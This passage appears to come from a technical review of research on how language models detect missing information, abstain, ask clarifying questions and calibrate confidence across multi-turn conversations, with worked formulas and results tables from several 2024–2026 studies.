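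A model may notice that information is missing and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores detection and abstention separately, using one judge prompt to check whether the response detected the missing condition and another to check whether it abstained.

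A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more needless refusals. The survey tested older models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its exact scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

### Rewarding models for stopping sooner

In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues reported that small reasoning models usually noticed missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway. In an experiment with 83 participants, by contrast, people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

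The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion to stop sooner, using the reward

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

where a is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10, reasons for 40 sentences and then abstains correctly, its reward is 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, its reward is about 0.92.

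A model could also score higher by waiting longer to mention the gap. The researchers checked for this and found that the first mention stayed in about the same place or came earlier.

After training, the models abstained on a larger share of unanswerable questions. The average increase was 0.175 in the detailed results, though the paper's summary gives 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, and reasoning on unanswerable questions shrank from 1,261 tokens to 591.

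Shorter reasoning probably wasn't the only reason abstention improved. Rewarding only correct answers and abstentions also improved it, with almost no change in reasoning length. A simple length penalty cut the reasoning to 243 tokens but reduced accuracy on answerable questions by 0.09. The clearest benefit of the new reward is that it reduces computation with little loss of accuracy.

The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, and the same model judge graded both. Part of what the models learned may therefore be what these questions look like and what this judge accepts.

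### Guesses that don't look like guesses

When a prompt is underspecified, a model can respond well by abstaining or by stating an assumption, as in "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache." The user can then see what the answer depends on and correct the assumption if it's wrong.

Models can rarely tell when partial information settles a question, according to *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), a study of five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues asked 142 factual questions in full and again without the name or phrase that identified their subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

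The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. They answered the other 471, and only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. The 27 were found by a computer search for particular wording, which may have missed some. The models were also told to be concise and used little or no reasoning, both of which could have made caveats less likely.

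Removing the subject caused errors. In 469 pairs where a model answered both versions, 97 answers were right only with the full question and 20 only with the shortened one. Still, 48% of the attempted answers to shortened questions were correct. Some of these questions evidently contained enough clues to identify the answer, as Sadi and colleagues acknowledge. Answering those directly was reasonable, so the 33.7% isn't a fair measure of how often models abstain when they should.

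The study also shows that graders can easily misjudge abstention. Two people graded the answers and agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time, but both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The researchers found the mistake only when they checked the labels against their own rules, and they changed 247 labels.

### Asking for what is missing

When the available information doesn't settle a question, the most useful reply is often to ask for the missing fact. The model then has to determine what to ask for and when it has enough information to answer.

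*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MT-InfoSeek, a test of this ability with 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The paper extends determinability beyond scores and thresholds, defining an answer as known if it is the same in every situation that fits the facts so far. A problem's difficulty depends on k, the smallest number of missing facts that would settle it, whatever those facts turned out to be.

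In a guessing game, for example, the animal might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The player can ask whether it has gills, whether it has feathers and whether it lays eggs. If it has gills, one question is enough. If it's the turtle, the player needs all three, so k is 3.

The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always detected that something was missing. In the logic problems, they classified only 0.6% of underspecified cases as complete. But they underestimated how much was missing. When two facts were needed, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model picked exactly the right two facts in more than 40% of problems, and telling the models how many they needed helped only a little.

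In conversation, models often stopped asking questions before they had enough information. Huang and colleagues measure this with *final sufficiency*, which is whether the facts a model has gathered determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives. This keeps lucky guesses from counting as success and separates poor questions from poor reasoning. When they supplied all the missing facts in the logic problems, the models answered correctly, so the failures came from not asking for those facts.

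When the first question was poor but the second was useful, 12 of 14 models ended up with enough information nearly as often as when the first had been useful. Asking the same number of questions over several turns often worked better than asking them all at once, probably because each answer helps the model choose its next question.

Final accuracy can hide these problems. MediQ, an older clinical test, gives a model part of a patient's history and lets it ask for more. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ's questions correctly without asking for anything. Partial information in MediQ is therefore often enough for a good guess, even when it doesn't settle the question. This makes it less alarming that models tested in AbstentionBench almost never abstained on MediQ's incomplete cases.

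## Does confidence follow the evidence as a conversation grows?

Asking for a missing fact helps only if the model can detect when it has enough information. Testers can check this by measuring the model's confidence after every turn. Most confidence measures read far too high early in a conversation, and some change after turns that contain no information.

In a guessing game, a user thinks of one of eight equally likely cities, and each hint rules out half of those that remain. Confidence in the best guess should be 1/8 before any hints, then 1/4, 1/2 and 1 after each successive hint. A message that reveals only that the city has roads should not change confidence, because all eight cities have roads. Such a message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and works as a placebo turn.

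### Four measures of confidence

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of confidence measure. The simplest is a number from 0 to 100 that the model states, with or without reasoning first. Another is agreement among samples, which the tester measures by asking the same question, say, 20 times and counting how often the same answer comes up.

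To measure *P(True)*, the tester shows the model its own answer, asks it to choose between "true" and "false", and records the probability it gives to "true". For *P(Sufficient)*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, the tester does the same but asks whether the information so far is enough to conclude that this exact answer is correct.

These measures would differ even for a perfect reasoner. With two cities left, P(True) should be 50% but P(Sufficient) should be 0%, because the hints don't yet single out one city. Agreement could be 50% if the reasoner picks at random, or 100% if it always names the city that comes first alphabetically.

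### Hints that narrow the answer

To create conversations in which information grows steadily, Zhang and colleagues had one language model, the Hinter, give hints about a secret object or city. After each hint, a second model, the Guesser, made its best guess and reported whether other answers still fitted. The game ended when the Guesser was right and reported that only one answer remained. The researchers excluded games that never reached this point, leaving 226 objects and 223 cities, with about eight turns per object and seven per city.

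The certificate prevents a lucky early guess from ending the game. But it is only a model's judgment, so some games may have stopped while a second answer was still possible. In one game, the first four hints place the city in Asia, inland, in a tropical climate and in Southeast Asia. The answer is Bogor in Indonesia, but Vientiane in Laos fits those four hints equally well.

Four open models then read the fixed transcripts and guessed after every turn. Because games differ in length, the researchers divided each turn's number by the length of its game, so that the third turn of six counts as the same *information level* as the fourth of eight. Their measure of calibration is

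InfoECE = average over levels of |accuracy − average confidence|

The second measure, *Kendall's τ*, shows whether confidence rises during a game:

τ = (pairs of turns where confidence rises − pairs where it falls) / all pairs of turns

In the game with eight cities, accuracy should be 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% over four turns. Suppose a model's confidence is 30%, 50%, 45% and 80%. The gaps are 17.5, 25, 5 and 20 points, so InfoECE, their average, is 16.9. Confidence rises in five of the six pairs of turns and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A model that reported 90%, 92%, 94% and 96% would have a perfect τ of 1 but an InfoECE of 48.1.

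A perfect reasoner won't always have a τ of 1, because a surprising hint can rightly lower its confidence. If one city has an 80% probability and another has 20%, a hint that is four times as likely if the second city is the answer brings both to 50%.

The next table gives the results on the city game for the two larger models. InfoECE is in percentage points, and lower is better.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 70B, InfoECE | Llama 3.1 70B, τ | Qwen2.5 72B, InfoECE | Qwen2.5 72B, τ |
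|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 65.5 | 0.17 | 67.0 | 0.53 |
| Stated after reasoning | 70.2 | 0.18 | 64.6 | 0.79 |
| Agreement among samples | 56.9 | 0.03 | 68.9 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 80.0 | 0.03 | 57.6 | 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 | 0.82 | 28.3 | 0.84 |

Most of these errors are large. A constant confidence of 0% would give an InfoECE roughly equal to the model's average accuracy, which was 18.6% for Llama and 16.1% for Qwen. Only P(Sufficient) with Llama had a lower error than that. In five of the eight combinations of model and guessing game, no measure clearly beat a constant 0%.

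P(Sufficient) has an advantage here that has little to do with calibration. It should stay near zero until the hints single out one answer, and accuracy in the city game is also low for most of the conversation, so P(Sufficient) is often close to accuracy. In the game with eight cities, even a perfect P(Sufficient) of 0%, 0%, 0% and 100% would have an InfoECE of 21.9, because P(Sufficient) isn't meant to predict accuracy.

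InfoECE can also miss errors that cancel each other out. Suppose that at one level a model has 90% confidence in the 50 answers it gets wrong and 10% in the 50 it gets right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 50%, so the error at that level is 0, even though the answers it is most confident in are all wrong. A tester should therefore also report AUROC or a Brier score at each level.

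### Turns that carry no information

Confidence might rise simply because the conversation is getting longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues replaced a real hint with a placebo turn, such as the question "Are there roads in the city?" and the answer "Yes". They compared confidence before the turn, after the placebo and after the real hint. The table shows average confidence (%) in the city game.

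| Model | P(True), before | After placebo | After hint | P(Sufficient), before | After placebo | After hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.2 | 88.1 | 95.2 | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 41.4 | 20.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the placebo raised P(True) slightly more than the real hint did. P(Sufficient) rarely rose after a placebo. Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength because the measure "penalizes" useless turns. But a placebo should ideally leave confidence unchanged, and Llama 3.1 70B's P(Sufficient) fell 11 points after a placebo, nearly as much as the 13 points it rose after a real hint. For Qwen2.5 72B, the real hint lowered P(Sufficient) about as much as the placebo did.

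Across all the measures, models and games, 18 of the 40 placebo comparisons showed a statistically significant change. If placebos had no effect, chance would produce about two. Real hints caused a significant change in 27 of the 40, so these measures respond to placebos as well as to information.

Some of the placebos may have had an effect because they were strange. In the object game, the placebos included "Is it what it is?" and "Is blue a kind of sound?" A model might reasonably become less sure that it understands a game in which someone asks such questions, so ordinary filler would be a better control.

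Confidence also depends on the format, even when the information is the same. Replacing the hints with a short summary changed accuracy very little, but it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's average P(Sufficient) in the object game from 34.8% to 15.3%.

### The same problem with different evidence

The hints in these games always arrive in the same order, so a model could score well on τ by raising its confidence a little after each hint. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) instead gave models the same question with different subsets of the evidence, called *evidence states*. They sampled ten answers from the model in each state and used the share that were correct as the model's success rate for that state.

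Their standard, *evidence-state calibration*, requires that confidence match the success rate on average and that it change by as much as the success rate does when the evidence changes.

The first part isn't enough by itself. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 10% of the time without a key fact and 90% of the time with it. A confidence of 50% in both states is right on average, but it doesn't show whether the key fact has arrived. Li and colleagues separate the two kinds of error:

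mean squared error = between-problem error + within-problem error

The between-problem part is the squared gap between a problem's average confidence and its average success rate. In the example, it is 0. The within-problem part measures how much confidence fails to follow changes in the success rate. In the example, the errors are +0.4 and −0.4, so this part is 0.16.

The proof is short. Let e be confidence minus success rate in one state. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the variance, because deviations from an average add up to zero. The square of the average e is the between-problem part, so the variance must be the within-problem part. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between two states drawn at random, and for states 1 and 2 that difference is

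e₂ − e₁ = change in confidence − change in success rate

In the example, the same state comes up twice in half of the random draws, so the difference is 0. In the other half, the difference is 0.8 in size, and its square is 0.64. The average squared difference is 0.32, and half of that is 0.16, as before. Averaging over problems, weighted by their number of states, completes the proof. If confidence stays the same whatever the evidence, the within-problem part can never be lower than the variance of the success rate.

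### Training a model to notice the decisive fact

Li and colleagues then trained models to predict their own success rates, a method they call *SuffiCE*. The prompt offers two choices, A for answering now and S for seeking more information, and the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to A. The model produces this estimate before it answers, when it could still ask a question instead.

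The experiments used four models and covered emergency hospital admissions, medical exam cases and MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from three paragraphs. SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the same probability before training. The largest drop was for Qwen3.5-9B on the exam cases, from 0.268 to 0.107. But using two fitted numbers to rescale the model's confidence from before training lowered the score to 0.134, so most of that improvement came from correcting the general level of confidence.

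Unlike rescaling, SuffiCE can change which states a model is more confident about. In some MuSiQue questions, each fact is needed to find the next. With only the first two of three paragraphs, the untrained model's confidence was 0.71, although the success rate was 0.06. SuffiCE reduced the confidence to 0.16. Missing paragraphs were replaced with related ones that didn't help answer the question, so the model couldn't detect missing evidence by counting paragraphs.

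*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports a similar danger. Models given one fact from a three-step chain tended to sound more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. But the experiment measured confidence partly by how many names an answer contained, and supplying a fact gives a model another name to repeat, which could raise its score.

One medical case shows the benefit and the limits of SuffiCE. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile and has a swollen abdomen. Only a biopsy can confirm that he has Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder.

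| Evidence | Success rate | Untrained confidence | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

SuffiCE's confidence rose at the right moment but was still too high before the biopsy. In general, it followed the evidence less closely for hospital admissions than for MuSiQue. The correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success was 0.39 to 0.47 for hospital admissions and 0.61 to 0.72 for MuSiQue.

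Training on one medical dataset also helped a model rank cases in the other, but its overall level of confidence didn't carry over. After training on exam cases, Qwen3.5-9B had a Brier score of 0.167 on hospital admissions, worse than its score of 0.124 before training. A developer would need to recalibrate the model's confidence for each new use.

### Success without sufficient evidence

A success rate depends on the model as well as the evidence, so a lucky or well-informed model can succeed even when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Given the same conversation history, a model that always says "She resigned" has a success rate of 100% if Dana resigned and 0% if the office dismissed her.

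Since the model can't distinguish the two cases, its best confidence estimate is its average success rate. If one departure in five is a dismissal and the clues are uninformative, that rate is 80%. Software that answers whenever confidence exceeds 75% would then tell the user that Dana resigned, although the conversation doesn't show whether Dana resigned or was dismissed.

The datasets contain similar cases. For hospital admissions, the model chooses among four diseases, and the average success rate was above 80%, compared with 25% for random guessing, even though many states left out scans or laboratory tests. A model can also fail when the evidence is sufficient. On a MuSiQue question about when the Republicans took control of the Senate, Qwen3.5-9B was right once in ten attempts with no evidence and only twice in ten with all three paragraphs, which together settled the question.

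Li and colleagues accept that sufficiency, as they define it, varies between models. This definition suits decisions about whether to answer or order another test, because those depend on how likely the answer is to be right. It works less well for questions about users' own lives, because a model can use general knowledge to guess what is common but can learn what happened only from the history. A tester should record whether the history determines the answer to each question, as well as how often the model answers correctly.

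### Comparison with an exact Bayesian reasoner

Another approach is to calculate what a model should believe. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models play twenty questions about animals and calculated the correct beliefs from the models' own judgments.

Suppose the candidates are a penguin, an eagle and a dog, all equally likely, and the answers so far are that the animal swims and has feathers. If the model gives the penguin a 0.9 chance of a "yes" to swimming and the eagle 0.1, is certain that both have feathers, and rules out the dog, Bayes' rule gives 90% for the penguin and 10% for the eagle. If the model, judging the whole history at once, gives the penguin only 60%, it contradicts its own judgments. Filbry and colleagues measure the contradiction with the *KL divergence*:

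KL = sum over animals of p × log(p/q)

where p is the Bayesian probability and q is the model's. Here it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. If the model had wrongly ruled out the eagle, the divergence would be about 1.06, even with a floor of one in a million on q. The measure therefore punishes early elimination much more than modest misjudgment.

Without reasoning, all five models diverged substantially after a few questions. The three that supported reasoning did much better with it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. When Filbry and colleagues supplied all the probabilities in an invented protein-classification task, reasoning models came close to the exact answer. Current models can therefore often do the calculation when they reason, so results without reasoning are a poor guide to what is possible.

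A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for example if it assigns a high probability to eagles being good swimmers. The calculation also assumes that, for a given animal, the answers to different questions are independent. If two questions mean nearly the same thing, the calculation counts the model's uncertainty twice, and a model that accounted for the overlap would appear inconsistent.

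Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used a simpler test in which models saw 100 coin flips, one per turn. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

so eight heads in ten flips give 75%. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. But the prompt told them to predict the next flip, and the best prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads. Some of the larger models' apparent overconfidence may therefore be a sensible choice of answer.

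In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B updated its beliefs in repeated games by about the right amount at first and by too little later. Models can evidently update too much or too little, depending on the task and the point in the conversation.

### When the user agrees or objects

A user's reaction is also evidence, and how much it should count depends on how reliable the user is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a model chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice from another model and was told how accurate that adviser was. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

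If the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90%. In this example, disagreement should therefore move confidence by 17 points and agreement by only 10. Kumaran and colleagues allowed for this difference by dividing each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule required, and still found that models gave too much weight to disagreement compared with agreement. This may be partly justified, because the prompt described the adviser as trained on the same data. Such an adviser might make the same mistakes as the model, so its agreement could deserve less weight than the formula gives it.

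Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. This is the same double counting that occurs when a model relies on its earlier replies.

Users can influence a model without objecting to anything. In another *BayesBench* task, models judged disputes that people had described on Reddit. The models favoured the person telling the story more when they talked with that person than when they only read the same evidence.

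Persuasion usually makes calibration worse. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured calibration error before and after a persuasive challenge. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the error rose from 22 to 42 percentage points for stated confidence, from 23 to 32 for P(True), and from 6 to 26 for *sequence likelihood*, a measure based on the average probability of the words in the answer. The model often gave up correct answers, and its confidence didn't fall enough to match. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activity in such conversations had an error of about 2 points after the challenge.

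### Do the measures agree?

The measures don't always move together. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) recorded four of them in the same conversations. One was a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity. Tran trained it to tell right first answers from wrong ones, then left it unchanged. The table gives the average change after the user's second message, for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. All four measures run from 0 to 1.

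| User's message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is right | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

A user's confirmation should normally raise confidence a little, but here it had almost exactly the same effect as asking again, so the confirmation apparently had no effect of its own. Stated confidence fell after every message, even when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed this steady fall, but the measures also disagreed in the other models Tran tested.

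The probe also shows why a measure that works on the first turn may not work later. Its output rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe seems to have tracked whether the model was sticking to its current answer. On questions not used to train the probe, this pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B but not for four other models.

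The answers themselves depended mainly on whether the user named an alternative. Qwen2.5-7B got 81 first answers wrong. Asking again corrected none of them, and objecting with the right answer corrected 65. Saying only "I think that's wrong" corrected 12, but it also made the model change 71 of its 119 right answers to wrong ones. A tester who uses such a challenge to check whether a model is sure will often cause it to abandon a correct answer.

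Even studies that use the same measure can get opposite results. Tran found that the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on trivia questions fell from 0.50 to 0.38 after a persuasive challenge. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that it rose from 0.44 to 0.58 for the same model on questions from the same dataset. The two studies worded their challenges and requests for a confidence figure differently. In Tran's study, stated confidence remained about 0.3 below accuracy both before and after the challenge, so the lower error wasn't a real improvement.

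## What else could explain a poor score?

A model can do badly on these tests without giving the history too much weight. It may have forgotten the instructions, for example, or the answer key may count a sensible reply as a mistake. These explanations predict different results, so a tester can usually check one by changing a single feature of the test.

### Forgotten instructions

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Each question appeared either on its own or after 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. In one version, the earlier conversation was ordinary chat between other people and older chatbots. In the rest, it was a series of multiple-choice questions with their answers, either from the sciences ("same-domain") or from subjects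 such as history and law ("cross-domain").

The researchers also varied the position of the instructions, which included the required answer format. After ordinary chat, the instructions always came just before the final question. With the multiple-choice histories, they came either only at the start or both at the start and just before the final question. The table shows accuracy with no history and after 64,000 tokens of history.

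| Model | No history | Ordinary chat | Cross-domain, instructions at start | Cross-domain, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 35.2% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.4% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 42.1% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 45.8% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1% | 39.2% | 20.5% | 41.6% |

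Gemini Flash lost 35 points when the instructions came only at the start, but 4 points when they were repeated before the question. The histories were equally long and unrelated to the question in both cases, so neither length nor irrelevance explains the difference. Same-domain histories lowered scores less, though Gemini Flash still fell to 34.0% when the instructions came only at the start. It stayed at 47.5% when they were repeated at the end.

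Three of the scores are below 25%, though a model confused by law questions should still have scored about that much by guessing among the four options. Hankache and colleagues read the replies and found that formatting problems caused most of the drop. Models often answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, sometimes after choosing the correct option. If Gemini Flash's readable answers were at least as accurate as guesses, at most about half of its replies were readable (12.8/25 = 51%).

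It isn't clear why the models dropped the format, since every earlier answer in the history followed it. But losing track of an instruction means giving the history too little weight, as in Myung's test with the five-sentence limit. The paper's summary reports a drop of up to 73%, which is Gemini Flash's fall from 47.6% to 12.8%, but this figure is very weak evidence about distraction.

The ordinary chat is a better guide. It lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 points (4.8 on average), and Claude Haiku's loss was smaller than the variation between runs. Most of these losses are similar, in relative terms, to those of the larger models on NoisyBench's retrieval and reasoning questions. Some of the loss may come from formatting errors, because the scores don't separate them from wrong answers. A tester can reduce this problem by repeating the instructions before the final question in every condition,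 and by having a person or a judge model read any reply the program can't.

### Length or content?

A long history might lower accuracy whatever it contains. In the GPQA study, ordinary chat lowered the six models' accuracy by an average of 3.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 4.8 points at 64,000, so making the chat sixteen times longer added only about one point to the loss. Hankache and colleagues suggest that some correct answers were so uncertain that even a short history could change them, while the rest stayed correct however long the history was.

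The cleanest way to separate the two explanations is to change the history's content while keeping its length the same. *The Right Source Is Not Enough*, the study of speech models in which two competing remarks replaced two neutral ones, also includes a longer version of that test. Each of its 300 histories has nine recorded remarks, only one of which matters for the question. The researchers made zero, one, two, four or eight of the others mention a particular wrong answer, replacing neutral remarks rather than adding new ones.

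When other speakers mentioned a wrong answer eight times rather than not at all, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 65.7% for MOSS and from 48.3% to 39.7% for MiMo. Each mention raised the log-odds of that answer against the correct one by an average of 0.26 for MOSS and 0.09 for MiMo. For MOSS, this means each mention multiplied the odds by about 1.3. At that rate, eight mentions would multiply them by about 8. Mentions of a different wrong answer left these odds almost unchanged. Being overwhelmed by the amount of speech would not explain why the models favoured the particular answer that the other speakers had mentioned.

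Some of the loss could still come from errors in recognizing speech. When the researchers replaced the recordings in the shorter test with accurate transcripts, MOSS's loss shrank from 5.5 points to 1.5, but MiMo's grew from 8.6 to 17.9, so these errors can't be the general explanation.

The answer format can also affect the score. In another part of the study, with 2,048 questions about invented dialogues, MiMo gave the distractor's answer 94 times when it had to choose from four options and 22 times when it answered in its own words. For MOSS, the figures were 175 and 151. A multiple-choice list repeats the distractor's answer just before the model replies, which an ordinary user doesn't do.

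None of this shows that length is harmless, because the nine-remark test has no shorter version for comparison. Placebo turns did change the models' confidence in the guessing games, but when Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies with neutral text, the length of that text made no difference. A test of distraction therefore needs both a neutral history of the same length and a condition with no history.

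### Compared with what?

A poor score also depends on the comparison. Gupta and colleagues compared each history with no history. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, instead compared a history from a different task with a history from the same task:

change = 100 × (score after a different task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

They did this so that the model would be in the middle of a conversation in both conditions. Otherwise, a lower score might come from the longer input or the mere presence of earlier turns rather than the change of task.

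But a same-task history can help the model, because it contains worked examples. GPT-3.5's results on the algebra questions show how much difference this makes. Its accuracy was 1.8% higher after film reviews than with no history, and 16.2% higher after other algebra questions. With no history as the baseline, the film reviews did no harm. With algebra history as the baseline, the same result becomes

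1.018 / 1.162 − 1 = −12.4%

Nothing about the model's answers has changed. The second figure counts the loss of useful examples as if it were interference.

This affects how to interpret Kawarada and colleagues' main finding. They tested four models on three text tasks and three tasks with images, after one, three or five earlier exchanges. After five exchanges, switching from text to images lowered scores by 19% to 43%, while switching from images to text lowered them by 1% to 8%. In the most extreme case, GPT-4.1-mini's score on questions about pictures was 62.6% lower after three multiple-choice mathematics questions than after three other questions about pictures. The opposite switch lowered its mathematics score by 4.8%.

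The paper concludes that models struggle to adapt when a conversation moves from text to images. That may be right, but scores on the image tasks also depend heavily on style. Two of the tasks expect a short answer, and the third scores a caption by how closely it matches captions that people wrote. A few example picture questions would show the model what kind of answer to give. Without them, it might describe the picture correctly but at too great a length. Because there is no score for the tasks without any history, we can't tell how much of the 62.6% comes from the mathematics hurting performance and how much from the picture questions helping it.

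The right baseline depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether to start a new chat before changing the subject needs the no-history comparison. The same-task comparison helps show which kinds of switch lower scores more than others. Running all three conditions on the same questions takes little extra work and allows both comparisons.

### Isn't it sensible to use what people mention?

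A model that uses every detail may be interpreting the user sensibly, because people seldom mention things that don't matter. This idea goes back to *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), which argues that people normally cooperate in conversation and that listeners rely on this to work out what speakers mean. One of its rules, the *maxim of relation*, is "Be relevant."

In one of Grice's examples, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener will look for a reason for the remark about prison, and may decide that the friend is the sort of person who would be tempted to steal. Grice also notes that unnecessary information can mislead people because they assume it has a point.

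*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) applies this argument to a well-known test of distraction. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added an irrelevant statement to school arithmetic problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. But if a problem mentions that four of the apricots on a tree are unusually small, a reader might suppose that the small ones don't count, since there seems to be no other reason to mention them.

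The original distractors were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 similar ones for the new test. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be irrelevant. One that passed was a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller order. One that failed was that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That could easily change the player's total, so the answer marked correct may be wrong.

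With all the distractors, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell roughly as much as Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. With only the 117, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence that bad distractors can produce most of an apparent loss, but a model chose which distractors to keep. A distractor that one strong model classifies as obviously irrelevant is probably one that other models will ignore, so the filter may have removed difficult distractors along with unfair ones. In a second check, Claude Opus kept about 36% of the distractors, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. That check has the same problem, and people would be better judges of which distractors to keep.

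The post also concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models, but its results suggest that the quality of the distractors mattered more than the age of the model. GPT-4o, one of the original models, also did well on the filtered problems, and the newer models did badly on the unfiltered ones.

The obvious reply to the relevance argument is that the correct answer doesn't change, because small apricots are still apricots. A careful reader can wonder why the size is mentioned and still count them all.

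This reply is especially strong when the detail comes from earlier in the conversation, because it already had a purpose there. The marathon runner mentioned a 26 km run to get a training plan, which is enough to explain why the number is there, and the words "Something else" mark a change of subject. Grice recognised that people legitimately change the subject, but admitted that he found it extremely hard to say how relevance shifts when they do.

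The reply is weak when a natural reading does change the answer, as with the basketball shots, or when a question has no single correct answer. Audrey might have liked the suggestion about taking her dogs to the park. Stored user memory is also an awkward case because software brings up the note, often with an instruction to use it. This gives the model some reason to treat the note as relevant, so an unwelcome personal remark may be due to the software as much as the model.

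Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* that people write mathematics for other people, so models should notice details that have no logical effect. In one experiment, GPT-4o turned equations into word problems and then tried to recover the equations. It produced the original version 52% of the time and the version with its sides reversed only 0.2%. The wording evidently preserved the order of the sides, which a purely symbolic solver would ignore. But noticing that order doesn't lead to a wrong solution, so this is weak support for using an irrelevant number in a calculation.

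A tester can check the relevance explanation by telling the model which information to use. In the speech study, telling the models to use only the first or second recording reduced distractor answers from 1,288 to 554 for MOSS and from 357 to 57 for MiMo, out of 8,192 questions. A mistaken assumption of relevance can't easily explain the errors that remained. It might not explain all the errors that the instruction prevented either, because the instruction also meant the models didn't have to find the right recording themselves.

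Some evidence also points to an influence too crude to count as interpretation. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, putting random material before a sentence made Llama 3.1 8B about ten times more likely to continue with a word from that material. That word's probability was still tiny, rising from about 0.03% to 0.35%, while the correct word's probability fell from 38% to 34%. A cooperative listener would have no reason to treat a random word as a hint.

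### How do people handle irrelevant information?

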